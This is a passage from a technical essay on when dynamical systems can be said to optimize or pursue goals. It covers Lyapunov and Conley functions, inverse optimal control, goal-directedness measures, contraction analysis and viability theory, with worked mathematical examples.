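The construction starts from an attractor and its repeller, the set of states whose trajectories do not end up at that attractor. Bernardi and colleagues describe it in these steps:

1. Give each state the value d/(d + d*), where d is its distance from the attractor and d* its distance from the repeller. The value is 0 on the attractor and 1 on the repeller, but it may rise along the way.
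2. Replace it by the highest value that the trajectory will reach from now on. This number can never rise, though it may stay level for a while.
3. Average that number over the future, giving later times exponentially less weight. The average falls all the way from repeller to attractor.

A compact system has at most countably many attractors, so Conley could add up the functions for all of them with weights 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. *The random case of Conley's theorem* (Liu, 2007) proves a version for random systems.

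The chain recurrent set can be the whole state space, in which case the function never decreases, so the theorem does not prove that every system optimizes something.

### Pure rotation

The simplest case is

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x

Every trajectory except the one resting at the origin is a circle, and the state returns to its starting point after 2π units of time. If V fell all the way around, it would need two different values at that point, so no function can fall steadily along these trajectories. The system does conserve some quantities, such as x² + y².

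If the system returns exactly to an earlier state, the argument doesn't need V to be continuous. Continuity matters when the system only comes close to its earlier states, as two such rotations do when they run side by side at speeds 1 and √2. The pair never repeats exactly, so one could pick a starting point on each trajectory and define V as minus the time elapsed since then. This V falls forever, but it takes very different values at neighboring states. A continuous V can't keep falling, because each near-return would have to bring it back close to its old value.

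The rotation describes the rolling ball without friction. With any friction, the ball spirals in to rest, and the converse theorems guarantee a function that decreases along the whole path. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* expresses this difference by writing the rule as a matrix times the gradient of the energy. Without friction, the matrix is antisymmetric, so it rotates the state without changing the energy.

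Over a short time, the rotation can still look like optimization. From the state (1, 0), x falls steadily from 1 to −1 during the first half turn, as if the system were minimizing x. *Defining optimization* discusses a more serious version of this problem. In an ergodic system, trajectories eventually spread out around the whole state space, so in some sense nothing is optimized in the long run. Physical systems often have such laws, yet they also contain optimization, such as people building houses. The paper proposes that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory. This seems right, but it means that a claim about optimization must specify a time span.

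### Controllers that are optimal for some cost

The same question arises for systems in which a controller chooses actions. Inverse optimal control starts with a controller that works and looks for a cost that it minimizes, whereas optimal control starts with the cost and looks for the best controller. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) describes the cost as "meaningful though not given a priori".

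Without the requirement that the cost be "meaningful", every controller would be optimal for some cost. If the cost is defined as the squared difference between the action taken and the action a given controller would take, that controller achieves the minimum cost of zero, no matter how badly it behaves. A meaningful cost has to penalize the state and the effort separately.

Rudolf Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, proved that a stabilizing controller of a linear system minimizes a cost of this kind if and only if the size of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. To find this size at a given frequency, one cuts the feedback loop, feeds in a wave of that frequency, subtracts the wave that comes back around the loop, and divides the size of the result by the size of the wave fed in.

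Consider a frictionless cart with position x and velocity v, which a motor pushes with force u = −k₁x − k₂v. Any positive k₁ and k₂ will bring the cart to rest at x = 0. Kalman's condition works out to k₂² ≥ 2k₁, and the cost that the controller minimizes is then the total over time of

k₁²x² + (k₂² − 2k₁)v² + u²

With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the cart moves like the rolling ball with friction c = 1, so the Lyapunov function x² + xv + v² falls along every trajectory. But for the controller to be optimal, the quadratic cost would need a weight of −1 on v², which would reward speed. So no quadratic cost that penalizes state and effort makes the controller optimal. Being optimal for some meaningful cost is therefore a real restriction, unlike having a Lyapunov function.

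In 1996 Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović studied nonlinear systems with disturbances, using a controller that applies, at each state, the smallest control input that makes a given function V fall at a required rate. *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (Krstić and Bhan, 2026) shows how to strengthen that input so that the controller becomes optimal and V becomes the remaining cost. If the cost of control effort is quadratic, doubling the input is enough. For dx/dt = u, with V = x²/2 required to fall at the rate x², the smallest input is −x. The doubled input, −2x, minimizes the total of x² + u²/4 over time.

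The doubling arises because, in the quadratic case, the calculated penalty on the state equals the rate at which V would fall if the controller pushed half as hard. The penalty is therefore positive only if the controller would still work at half strength. This gives an inverse-optimal controller a safety margin, whether or not the cost it minimizes matters to anyone. *Unifying Controller Design for Stabilizing Nonlinear Systems with Norm-Bounded Control Inputs* (2024) uses the half-strength test to prove that a family of controllers is inverse optimal.

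Krstić and Bhan also partly reverse the usual order of work. The engineer chooses the penalty on control effort first, and the controller and the penalty on the state follow from it. They call the result "half-direct-optimal"; the penalty on the state, which is half of the objective, is still fitted afterwards.

### What makes a function a goal?

Naming the goal before the run prevents the crudest kind of fitting, but it isn't enough, because anyone who knows a stable system's rule can compute Massera's Lyapunov function before the first run and say the goal is to decrease it. The goal has to come from somewhere other than the system's rule, such as a customer's order or the rules of chess. *Optimization*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, has a similar requirement, defining an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a "given" ordering of the states.

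One could also require the function to be simple. That would exclude many contrived functions, but applying the requirement to V would exclude good ones too. For example, checkmate can be defined in a sentence, but the number of moves left to checkmate is a very complicated function of the position. It makes more sense to require a simple target or a simple cost per step. Even a simple goal adds little if the system's rule is just as simple. "It minimizes x²" is no shorter than dx/dt = −x, whereas "it plays for checkmate" is far shorter than a table of a chess program's replies to every position.

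Flint's definition requires the target to be small relative to the basin, which excludes the capped bottle and a gas spreading through a room. Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) includes an example that may also fail this requirement. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule, depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The paper uses it to define two of Flint's measures precisely: robustness to disturbance, and retargetability, the ease of redirecting a system toward a different target. One of its examples of an optimizing system is death. A commenter objected that "dead" states are not a small target, because there are so many ways to be dead that they fill much of the basin.

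They replied that they had meant the completely empty board, which is a single state that many sparse boards reach. This answers the objection about size but creates a worse problem, because if the empty board qualifies, so does any finite pattern. For example, a two-by-two block of live cells is stable, and isolated cells scattered far from it die at the next step, leaving only the block. They noticed this themselves and revised the post. The commenter was less troubled and offered a case from astronomy. If two planets 20 light-years away are falling toward each other, the universe as a whole, people included, is an optimizing system for their collision. The commenter suggested splitting such a system into causally independent parts and judging each separately.

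If progress must survive disturbance, the rotation doesn't qualify, because nothing returns the state to its original circle after a push. Neither does a subtler example from Bernardi and colleagues, a ring on which every state along one arc is at rest and every other state moves clockwise. The system makes progress by the measure of a continuous function that decreases wherever the state moves and increases again along the resting arc. But tiny nudges can carry the state across that arc, and then it goes around again. The whole ring is chain recurrent, so Conley's function is constant on it. Chain recurrence is therefore a fairly exact test for progress that arbitrarily small disturbances can undo.

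Retargeting is the most useful of these requirements for ruling out fitted functions, because it calls for an experiment. If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 20 to 23 degrees, the goal "match the dial" predicts the room's new temperature, while a function fitted to one run at 20 degrees does not. Likewise, reversing the sign of a chess program's scoring rule and changing nothing else should make it play to lose.

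Yet a ball in a movable bowl meets all of these requirements. Its target, the lowest point of the bowl, is simple, can be named in advance, and is tiny compared with the basin. The ball returns there after a push, and sliding the bowl gives it a new target. So although the requirements can distinguish goals from fitted functions, they can't distinguish an agent from a ball in a bowl. This supports the choice in *Defining optimization* to count attractors as optimizers, because conditions strict enough to exclude the ball would probably exclude thermostats too.

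### Scoring a goal by its predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can justifiably ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. Their score measures how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

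In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely, and sees where the cheese is. For each possible success rate, they take the most random behavior that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal. They then pick the behavior that best predicts what the mouse does. The score is the average log probability this behavior gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a coin toss, which is −0.69. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance counts as equally good evidence that the outcome is no accident.

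Suppose a mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. Its behavior is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time, and its score for cheese is 0. If the observer may propose "turning left" as the goal, the score rises to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of permitted goals is rich enough. To avoid this, they define goals over outcomes rather than actions, and they mention a penalty on complex goals as an alternative.

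They also tested the measure on a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal region beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they widened the region from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true goal fell, because more policies would have done well by luck. This supports requiring a small target. But when they let an algorithm search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The best policy headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behavior better. A fitted goal can therefore predict behavior very well and still differ from the one the designer rewarded.

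The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in their first move leads them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and watching the response might separate true goals from spurious ones, and that examining the mechanism could in principle do better than any measure of behavior. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger takes the mechanistic approach and reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally. This definition avoids fitting a goal to behavior, but applying it requires finding the search inside the system.

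MacDermott and colleagues think that computing the score with respect to a language model's output text would not be very informative, since that text is the model's own action. Any potential fitted to a model's outputs has the same problem, unless it also predicts outputs left out of the fit.

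## What does contraction analysis guarantee?

A system contracts if any two of its trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate, in a suitable measure of distance. Because contraction analysis compares trajectories with each other, an engineer can use it to show that a system will settle down before working out where it will settle. To use a Lyapunov function, which measures progress toward a target, the engineer would have to specify the target first.

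Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine named contraction analysis in 1998. In *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, Davydov and Bullo (2024) trace the idea to Stefan Banach's work of 1922 and list eight identical or closely related conditions that researchers had published separately, often without knowing of the others.

### Neighboring trajectories

Take a flow dx/dt = f(x) and two states a tiny displacement δ apart. The displacement changes because f differs slightly between the two states:

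dδ/dt = J(x)δ

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entries give how fast each component of f changes with each coordinate. The squared length of δ changes at the rate

d‖δ‖²/dt = δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δ

Half of J + Jᵀ is the symmetric part of J. The rest of J turns δ without changing its length. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is the rate of stretching in the worst direction. If it is at most −λ at every state, for some positive λ, then

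‖δ(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λt)·‖δ(0)‖

The same bound holds for states that are far apart. If two such states are joined by a straight line and every point on the line moves with the system, each short piece of the line shrinks by at least the factor e^(−λt), where λ is the contraction rate. The whole curve therefore shrinks by at least that factor too, and the distance between its ends can't exceed its length.

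If the rule doesn't change over time, the system must also converge to an equilibrium. A trajectory and the same trajectory shifted by one unit of time are both solutions, so the gap between them shrinks exponentially and the total distance still to travel is finite. There can be only one equilibrium, because two would stay a fixed distance apart. The speed ‖f(x)‖ also falls exponentially, so it serves as a Lyapunov function that doesn't require knowing where the equilibrium is.

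The two-variable system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ fails this test under ordinary Euclidean distance. The symmetric part of its Jacobian has eigenvalues 4 and −6, so some neighboring trajectories initially separate at a rate of 4, even though every trajectory converges to the origin. Measuring x₁ in units ten times as large changes the eigenvalues to −0.5 and −1.5, and the system then contracts at a rate of 0.5.

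A discrete map is contracting if one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor below 1. For the ball in oil, observed once per unit of time, the factor is about 0.37.

### A distance that varies from state to state

One choice of units for the whole state space isn't always enough, so Lohmiller and Slotine let the units vary. A metric M(x) gives each state its own matrix, and the squared length of a displacement there is δᵀM(x)δ. Because M changes as the state moves, the condition gains a term:

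dM/dt + JᵀM + MJ ≤ −2λM

The inequality means that δᵀLδ ≤ δᵀRδ for every vector δ, where L and R are the matrices on its left and right sides. The distance between two states is now the length of the shortest path between them, and it shrinks at the rate λ.

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ shows how contraction can depend on the choice of metric. Every state between −1 and 1 converges to 0. In ordinary distance, though, neighboring states move apart while |x| is above about 0.58, because the one closer to the edge of this basin moves inward more slowly. In the coordinate z = x/√(1 − x²), the system becomes dz/dt = −z, which contracts at a rate of 1 throughout the basin. The corresponding metric, 1/(1 − x²)³, makes the edge infinitely far from the center.

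According to Davydov and Bullo, any system with an exponentially stable equilibrium contracts in some metric throughout that equilibrium's basin. This converse theorem is as uninformative as those for Lyapunov functions if the observer can choose the metric afterwards.

Distance can shrink under some metrics even when trajectories move apart in ordinary distance. Under dx/dt = x, trajectories starting at 1 and 2 move apart forever, but z = 1/x obeys dz/dt = −z, so the distance between their values of z shrinks exponentially. This happens because the ordinary distance that corresponds to one unit of z grows faster than the gap between the trajectories. *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2026) rules this out by keeping the metric between two fixed multiples of ordinary distance. The lower limit alone ensures that contraction in the metric eventually shrinks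 ordinary distance too.

Finding a metric is usually the hard part of proving contraction, and Davydov and Bullo know of no comprehensive, widely accepted software for finding one. The best possible contraction rate is also still unknown for some fairly simple systems. But many systems are known to be contracting. Bullo's textbook *Contraction Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2026) works through neural networks, population models and traffic models, among others.

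### Contraction and convexity

For gradient flow on a loss, the Jacobian is minus the Hessian, the symmetric matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The flow therefore contracts at rate α in Euclidean distance exactly when the loss is α-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least α in every direction at every state. Gradient descent on such a loss also contracts if the steps are small enough.

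Contraction is a stricter condition than the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which concerns only how fast the loss falls. The rippled parabola x² + 3 sin²x satisfies that inequality, but its second derivative at x = π/2 is −4, so nearby gradient-flow trajectories separate there. In a plane, the loss x₁² also satisfies the inequality, but it has a line of minima. Its gradient flow can't contract in any metric, because two states on that line never approach each other.

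In *Beyond Convexity*, Wensing and Slotine (2018) extended the link between convexity and contraction to losses that are convex only in a suitable geometry. They proved that gradient flow converges exponentially to a unique global minimum if it contracts in at least one metric. Contraction ensures a single resting point, and since the loss falls along every trajectory, that point must be the minimum.

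One of their examples is the loss x₁² + x₂² + x₁²x₂². At the state (2, 2) it curves downward in one direction, and neighbors in that direction separate at a rate of 6. The flow nevertheless contracts everywhere at a rate of 2 in the metric

M(x) = [ 2 + x₁²  −x₁x₂ ; −x₁x₂  2 + x₂² ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. This metric is curved, so no change of coordinates could have produced it.

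Wensing and Slotine also considered natural gradient flow, which is steepest descent with distance given by a metric M. It contracts in M at a rate α exactly when the loss is α-strongly convex along the shortest paths of M. Their example is the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimization methods:

f = 100(x₁² − x₂)² + (x₁ − 1)²

The minimum of the Rosenbrock function lies in a long curved valley. In the coordinates z₁ = 10(x₁² − x₂) and z₂ = x₁ − 1, the loss is z₁² + z₂², a round bowl. Natural gradient flow in the metric matching these coordinates contracts at a rate of 2, whereas ordinary gradient flow near the minimum converges along the valley floor at a rate of only 0.4. But this approach requires knowing the right coordinates, and Wensing and Slotine note that, outside special cases, there is no general procedure for recognizing losses that are convex in some geometry.

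### The rate and the dimension

The contraction rate depends on the direction that contracts most slowly, not on a sum over directions. A million separate balls in oil contract at a rate of 1, just as one ball does. At each state, the condition is one inequality on one eigenvalue, whatever the dimension. So if Hägele and colleagues' exponential claim is about the number of conditions needed at each state, contraction analysis does not support it. This argument does not cover the work of finding a metric and checking the inequality at every state.

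The rate can still fall as a system grows, if its parts push on each other. Suppose each of n balls in oil returns to its low point at a rate of 1, but also pushes every other ball in the direction of its own displacement, at 0.01 times that displacement. Contraction is slowest when all the balls move together, at a rate of 1 − 0.01(n − 1). Ten balls contract at a rate of 0.91, and 101 don't contract at all. If the factor were 0.5/n instead of 0.01, the rate would stay above 0.5 for any number of balls. Rules for combining contracting parts depend on keeping the total of these influences small.

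The size of the noise can also depend on the dimension, and how it does so depends on how distance is measured. *Weak and semi-contraction theory* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives the case of independent normal noise with variance s² in each of n coordinates. The expected squared length of the noise is ns², while the expected square of its largest coordinate is only about 2 ln(n)·s². With a million coordinates, these are 1,000,000s² and about 28s². Which measure matters depends on whether the goal is sensitive to the total error or only to the error in the worst coordinate.

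### Disturbances and moving goals

Suppose a disturbance of size at most R pushes on a contracting system at every moment. The gap between the disturbed trajectory and an undisturbed one then obeys

d(gap)/dt ≤ −λ·gap + R

The pull that closes the gap grows with the gap, but the disturbance doesn't, so the two balance when the gap is R/λ. With λ = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the gap eventually falls to 0.2 or less, however large it was at the start.

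A Lyapunov function alone doesn't guarantee that the state stays bounded under a bounded disturbance. Under dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²), the function V = x² decreases everywhere outside the origin, and every trajectory converges to the origin. But the pull toward the origin never exceeds 0.5, so a constant push of 0.6 sends the state to infinity.

The same reasoning covers a goal that moves. Let the rule be f(x, θ), where θ is an outside input such as a thermostat's dial, and suppose that the system contracts at a rate c for every fixed θ. If changing θ changes f by at most ℓ times as much, the distance between the state and its moving equilibrium eventually satisfies

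distance ≤ (ℓ/c²)·(fastest rate of change of θ)

If a room's temperature closes the gap to the dial setting at a rate of 4 per hour, ℓ and c are both 4. When someone turns the dial up steadily by 2 degrees an hour, the room lags by half a degree. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, adds that a controller given the rate of change of θ can correct for it in advance, and the lag then decays to zero. A contracting system can therefore be easy to retarget if its goal comes from outside.

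### How noise accumulates

Random noise often has no upper limit, so the bound R/λ may not apply. The simplest case to work out is a single number that changes in steps:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t)

At each step w(t) is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance s². The map contracts if a is between −1 and 1. Suppose that many runs start from the same state, and let v(t) be the variance of x(t) across them. Each step multiplies the old deviation by a, and so its variance by a², and then adds independent noise:

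v(t+1) = a²·v(t) + s²

| a | Variance after 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6 s² | 5.3 s² | Settles at 5.3 s² |
| 0.99 | 9.2 s² | 44 s² | Settles at 50 s² |
| 1 | 10 s² | 100 s² | Grows by s² per step |
| 1.1 | 27 s² | About 900 million s² | Grows exponentially |

With a = 0.9, each step removes 19% of the existing variance and adds s², so the variance rises until the two balance at s²/0.19, or about 5.3 s². With a = 1, nothing removes old deviations, and with a = 1.1, each step magnifies them. Over ten steps, a = 0.99 looks almost the same as a = 1, so growing variance in a short run is weak evidence that the variance will keep growing.

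This makes precise Hägele and colleagues' remark that variance accumulates unless something actively corrects it. Their example of such a correction is ensembling, or combining the results of several runs. In the scalar system, averaging ten independent runs divides the variance by ten but doesn't change how it grows. With a = 1, the variance of the average still rises by s²/10 per step. To stop the growth, something has to reduce deviations during the run.

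They also argue that such correction will often be impractical in the real world, because many actions are irreversible. But contraction doesn't require undoing anything. A driver who drifts to the left can't take back the drift, but can still steer to the right. The argument is stronger for deviations that no later action can make up for, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

The correction also doesn't have to grow with the deviation. The walker who steps toward home with probability 0.6 has the same bias at any distance, yet stays close to home after arriving. Contraction is therefore sufficient but not necessary to keep variance bounded.

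Even in a contracting system, separate runs don't converge exactly if each has its own noise. With a = 0.9, the difference between two such runs settles at a variance of 10.5 s². If both runs use the same random numbers, the noise cancels from the difference, which shrinks by 10% per step. *Continuous-Time Stochastic Contraction Induced by Common White Noise* (Koo, Lee and Shim, 2026) gives conditions for convergence under shared noise in continuous time that are necessary and sufficient under mild assumptions.

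Shared noise can also make a system contract when it otherwise wouldn't. One example is equivalent to a ball in oil on a track with two dips. Without noise, two balls in different dips stay apart forever. If the same random pushes act on both balls, they end up moving together, but they keep wandering from one dip to the other instead of settling in either.

### Agreement on the wrong target

Contraction makes trajectories converge to one another but doesn't determine where they go. The system dx/dt = −(x − b) contracts at a rate of 1 for every value of b, including values that are not the intended goal. Lohmiller's doctoral thesis, *Contraction analysis of nonlinear systems*, presents this separation as an advantage because the analysis is simpler when convergence and limit behavior are "in a sense treated separately".

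*Regularized Model Predictive Control via Contractivity and Implicit Lur'e Analysis* (2026) shows that all trajectories of a contracting linear system with a controller converge to the origin if the controller applies no input there, since the origin is then an equilibrium. If the controller's rule instead varies periodically over time, the trajectories all converge to one repeating cycle and may never come to rest.

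If the system contracts at a rate c and its rule is fixed, one calculation shows how far off the destination can be:

distance from the intended target to the true equilibrium ≤ ‖f(target)‖/c

Suppose the room with a rate of 4 per hour is meant to settle at 20 degrees, but at 20 degrees it is still warming by 12 degrees an hour. It will settle within 3 degrees of the intended temperature, in this case at exactly 23. Checking where a system settles is therefore much easier than proving contraction, as long as someone can write down the target as a state.

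Strong contraction makes a wrong destination harder to escape. If someone opens a window to cool the overheated room and then closes it, the room returns to 23 degrees. Only a change to the thermostat or its setting has a lasting effect. In the noisy scalar system, reducing a lowers the variance around the destination but doesn't correct any error in the destination itself. Stronger contraction can thus lower error incoherence, the share of error that comes from variation between runs, while the system still moves toward the wrong destination.

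### Systems with several outcomes

No system with two separate stable outcomes can contract over its whole state space, because the two outcomes never approach each other. The track with two dips is an example, and no choice of metric makes it contract everywhere. If a system has to serve many goals and receives its goal only once, at the start, it has to store that goal in its state, and contraction in every direction would erase it.

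One way around this is to require contraction in only some directions. Jafarpour, Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2020) developed this idea as semi-contraction, which uses a measure of distance that ignores certain directions. In the thermostat example, the state could include both the room's temperature and the dial setting, which stays where someone left it. The difference between temperature and setting then shrinks exponentially, so trajectories approach the line of states where the two match. The setting determines where on the line they end up. For a system with many goals, this requirement is more suitable than full contraction.

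Weak contraction requires only that distances between trajectories never grow. Jafarpour and colleagues proved that the trajectories of such a system are either all bounded or all unbounded, and that an asymptotically stable equilibrium attracts every trajectory, not only those that start nearby. The frictionless rotation is also weakly contracting, but its equilibrium isn't asymptotically stable because trajectories circle it forever.

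The loss rules out this circling in a gradient flow. Wensing and Slotine show that if a gradient flow is weakly contracting in some metric and has one bounded trajectory, every trajectory converges to a global minimum, and the global minima form a connected set. (They call this "semi-contracting", a term that Jafarpour and colleagues use differently.) Wensing and Slotine compare such sets to the valleys of equally good solutions found when training large neural networks. But the result doesn't apply to the whole training landscape, because neighboring trajectories separate at its saddle points, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

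A system can also contract within a region. Suppose the ball in oil on the track with two dips obeys dx/dt = x − x³, which puts the dips at −1 and 1. The system contracts in the regions x > 0.6 and x < −0.6. For the usual conclusions to hold, trajectories must also stay in the region. Between 2 and 3, the contraction inequality holds by a wide margin, but every trajectory leaves toward 1, and the interval contains no equilibrium. The definition of contraction in *SPPID* (2026) requires that trajectories stay in the region and that the region contain the straight line between any two of its states.

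Davydov and Bullo suggest looking for a ball that trajectories cannot leave, centered on a state where the system moves slowly. If the system contracts at a rate c throughout a ball of radius r, no trajectory can leave the ball as long as the speed at its center is at most cr, because the inward pull at the boundary is then at least as strong as the drift at the center. With steady disturbances of size R, the speed at the center plus R must be at most cr. If normally distributed noise is added at every step, no bounded region is guaranteed to contain a trajectory forever, because a large enough disturbance will eventually occur.

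## What does viability theory say about staying within limits and reaching a target?

Contraction analysis often needs a region that trajectories can't leave. Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s on, studies such regions for systems that have several possible motions at each state. The system has to stay within limits, such as a safe range of temperatures, but doesn't have to maximize anything. The power plant operator in Hägele and colleagues' story faces this kind of problem, having to prevent a meltdown but not to reduce a loss at every step.

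The rule of change gives each state x a set F(x) of possible velocities:

dx/dt ∈ F(x)

With economies and living systems in mind, Aubin and Cellina (1982) argue in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* that optimal control assumes a decision maker who knows the future perfectly and fixes the whole trajectory at the start. Evolution has no such decision maker, and it requires only that whatever survives keeps satisfying the conditions for survival.

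### Nagumo's condition

Take first a system without choices, dx/dt = f(x), and a closed set K of permitted states. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo proved that a trajectory can stay in K from every starting state in K if and only if the velocity never points out of K:

f(x) ∈ T(x) for every x in K

T(x) is the set of directions that are tangent to K at x or point into K. Precisely, v belongs to T(x) if, for some sequence of positive times s approaching zero, the distance from x + sv to K divided by s also approaches zero. In the interior of K every direction qualifies, so the condition matters only at the boundary. The function f must be continuous, and its size must grow at most linearly with the size of the state, so that the state can't become infinite in finite time.

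If K is the set where a smooth function h is at least zero, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, provided the gradient of h is nonzero there. The function h = x³ shows why the gradient matters. It describes the set x ≥ 0, and under dx/dt = −1 it satisfies dh/dt = 0 at x = 0, yet the state leaves the set. According to *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 2018), mathematicians forgot Nagumo's theorem and rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years.

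Suppose a hundred rooms must each stay between 18 and 24 degrees. The permitted set is a box with 2¹⁰⁰ corners, but Nagumo's condition imposes only 200 requirements, two for each room. A room at 18 degrees must not be cooling and a room at 24 must not be warming, whatever the temperatures of the others. The number of requirements for keeping a trajectory inside the box therefore grows linearly with the number of rooms, even though the number of corners grows exponentially.

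If a system has choices, then at every state x in K at least one available velocity must belong to T(x). That single choice must meet every requirement that applies at x. For example, a heater that can warm only one of two rooms at a time can keep either room from getting too cold when only that room is at 18 degrees, but it fails when both are.

This version, the viability theorem, requires the sets F(x) to be closed, convex and bounded by a common limit. The velocities available at states near x must also be close to velocities available at x. Convexity means that any average of two available velocities is also available. Without it, a system may have no trajectory from some states. For example, suppose a unit heats a room at full power below 20 degrees, cools it at full power above 20, and must do one or the other at exactly 20. No trajectory can start at 20 degrees, because the unit would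 immediately reverse any change in temperature. Allowing averages lets the temperature stay constant.

Aubin and Cellina apply the theorem to an economy in which prices are the control and consumers adjust what they consume in response to them, without knowing what anyone else is doing. If no consumer ever spends more than they earn, then under some further assumptions, some path of prices keeps total consumption within the available resources forever, without anyone having to maximize anything.

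### A braking car

The limits often fail Nagumo's condition somewhere, and from some permitted states the system will eventually exceed the limits whatever actions are chosen. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system within the limits forever. It is the largest closed subset of the permitted states that satisfies Nagumo's condition.

A car is at distance d from a wall and moving toward it at speed v. The driver chooses a deceleration u, which can't exceed b:

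dd/dt = −v,  dv/dt = −u

The only limit is d ≥ 0. A moving car that has reached the wall breaks Nagumo's condition whatever the driver does, because braking changes the speed and not, at that instant, the position. The driver has to act earlier. Full braking stops the car in v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it needs a distance of v²/(2b), and the kernel is

v² ≤ 2bd

With b = 5 m/s² and d = 10 m, the highest safe speed is 10 m/s. At 12 m/s the car needs 14.4 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later, at 6.6 m/s. An observer who checks only whether the car has crossed the limit detects no problem until the collision.

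On the edge of the kernel, the driver's only safe action is to brake fully, because 2bd − v² changes at the rate −2v(b − u), which is negative for a moving car unless u = b. Inside the kernel, the driver has some freedom. For example, at 8 m/s the car needs 6.4 m to stop, so the driver can coast for another 3.6 m before braking fully.

The capture basin of a target (Aubin's "viable-capture basin") is the set of states from which some choice of actions reaches the target in finite time without first leaving the limits. Suppose the target is to stop at a mark 2 m from the wall, and the car can accelerate but not reverse. From 10 m from the wall, the driver can do this only at speeds up to 8.9 m/s. At 9.5 m/s the car can still stop before the wall, but not at the mark, so this state is in the kernel but outside the capture basin.

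A capture basin differs from a basin of attraction because it requires only that some choice of controls would reach the target while staying within the limits. For example, a driver who starts in the capture basin at 8 m/s will still hit the wall if they fall asleep.

A tangency test also identifies the capture basin. *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* describes the basin as the largest closed set that contains the target, lies within the limits, and satisfies Nagumo's condition for systems with choices at every point outside the target. This works only if the system can't stay outside the target forever without breaking the limits. Otherwise, a car parked halfway to the target would pass the test without ever reaching it.

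The car's kernel has a simple formula, but most kernels have to be computed numerically, often on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Progress as a limit

Lyapunov's method requires a function V to fall, while viability theory requires a state to stay in a set. Aubin's graph theorem turns the first requirement into the second by adding one coordinate, y, which decays at a chosen rate a:

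dx/dt = f(x),  dy/dt = −ay

Consider the region on or above the graph of V, where y ≥ V(x). The theorem states that this region is viable for the enlarged system if and only if every starting state has a trajectory with

V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))·e^(−at)

If the enlarged system starts on the graph, with y = V(x(0)), then y decays to V(x(0))·e^(−at) by time t. The state is therefore on or above the graph at time t exactly when V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))·e^(−at). Starting with a larger y only loosens this bound.

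If V is smooth, Nagumo's condition for this region reduces to dV/dt ≤ −aV, the usual condition for exponential decrease. But V doesn't have to be smooth. For a system without choices, Aubin assumes that f is continuous and grows at most linearly, and that V is nonnegative and lower semicontinuous. V may be infinite at some states but must be finite somewhere. Lower semicontinuity means that V at a point can be lower than the values it approaches nearby, but not higher, which makes the region above the graph closed. For systems with choices, Aubin and Cellina prove a related theorem in which V is continuous and F meets the conditions of the viability theorem. The required rate of fall can depend on the state and the velocity, provided it is lower semicontinuous in both and convex in the velocity. The theorem guarantees that V falls along at least one trajectory, but not necessarily along all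 of them.

Requiring progress is therefore like adding one more limit in a space with one more dimension.

The theorem can also be used to replace a measure of progress that fails with one that works. In the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, the distance to the origin rises along part of the trajectory from (0, 1), so the region above the graph of the distance function isn't viable. The viability kernel of that region is the region above the graph of the smallest function that is at least the distance and falls at the rate a. The value of this function at x is the highest value of e^(at) times the distance along the trajectory from x.

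At (0, 1), this value is about 3.7 for a = 0, where the function only has to avoid rising, and about 7.4 for a = 0.5. For a = 1 it is infinite, because the distance eventually shrinks like t·e^(−t), slightly too slowly for any finite function above it to decay like e^(−t). Aubin (1988) studied the same problem in *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions* for systems that can have more than one possible velocity at each state.

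### Control barrier functions

A controller that follows Nagumo's condition literally can ignore the limit until it reaches the edge, where a small error in the model or a late reaction is enough to cross it. Engineers now often use a condition that applies inside the safe set too. In the version that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey, the safe set is again where h ≥ 0, and at every state some available action must satisfy

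dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

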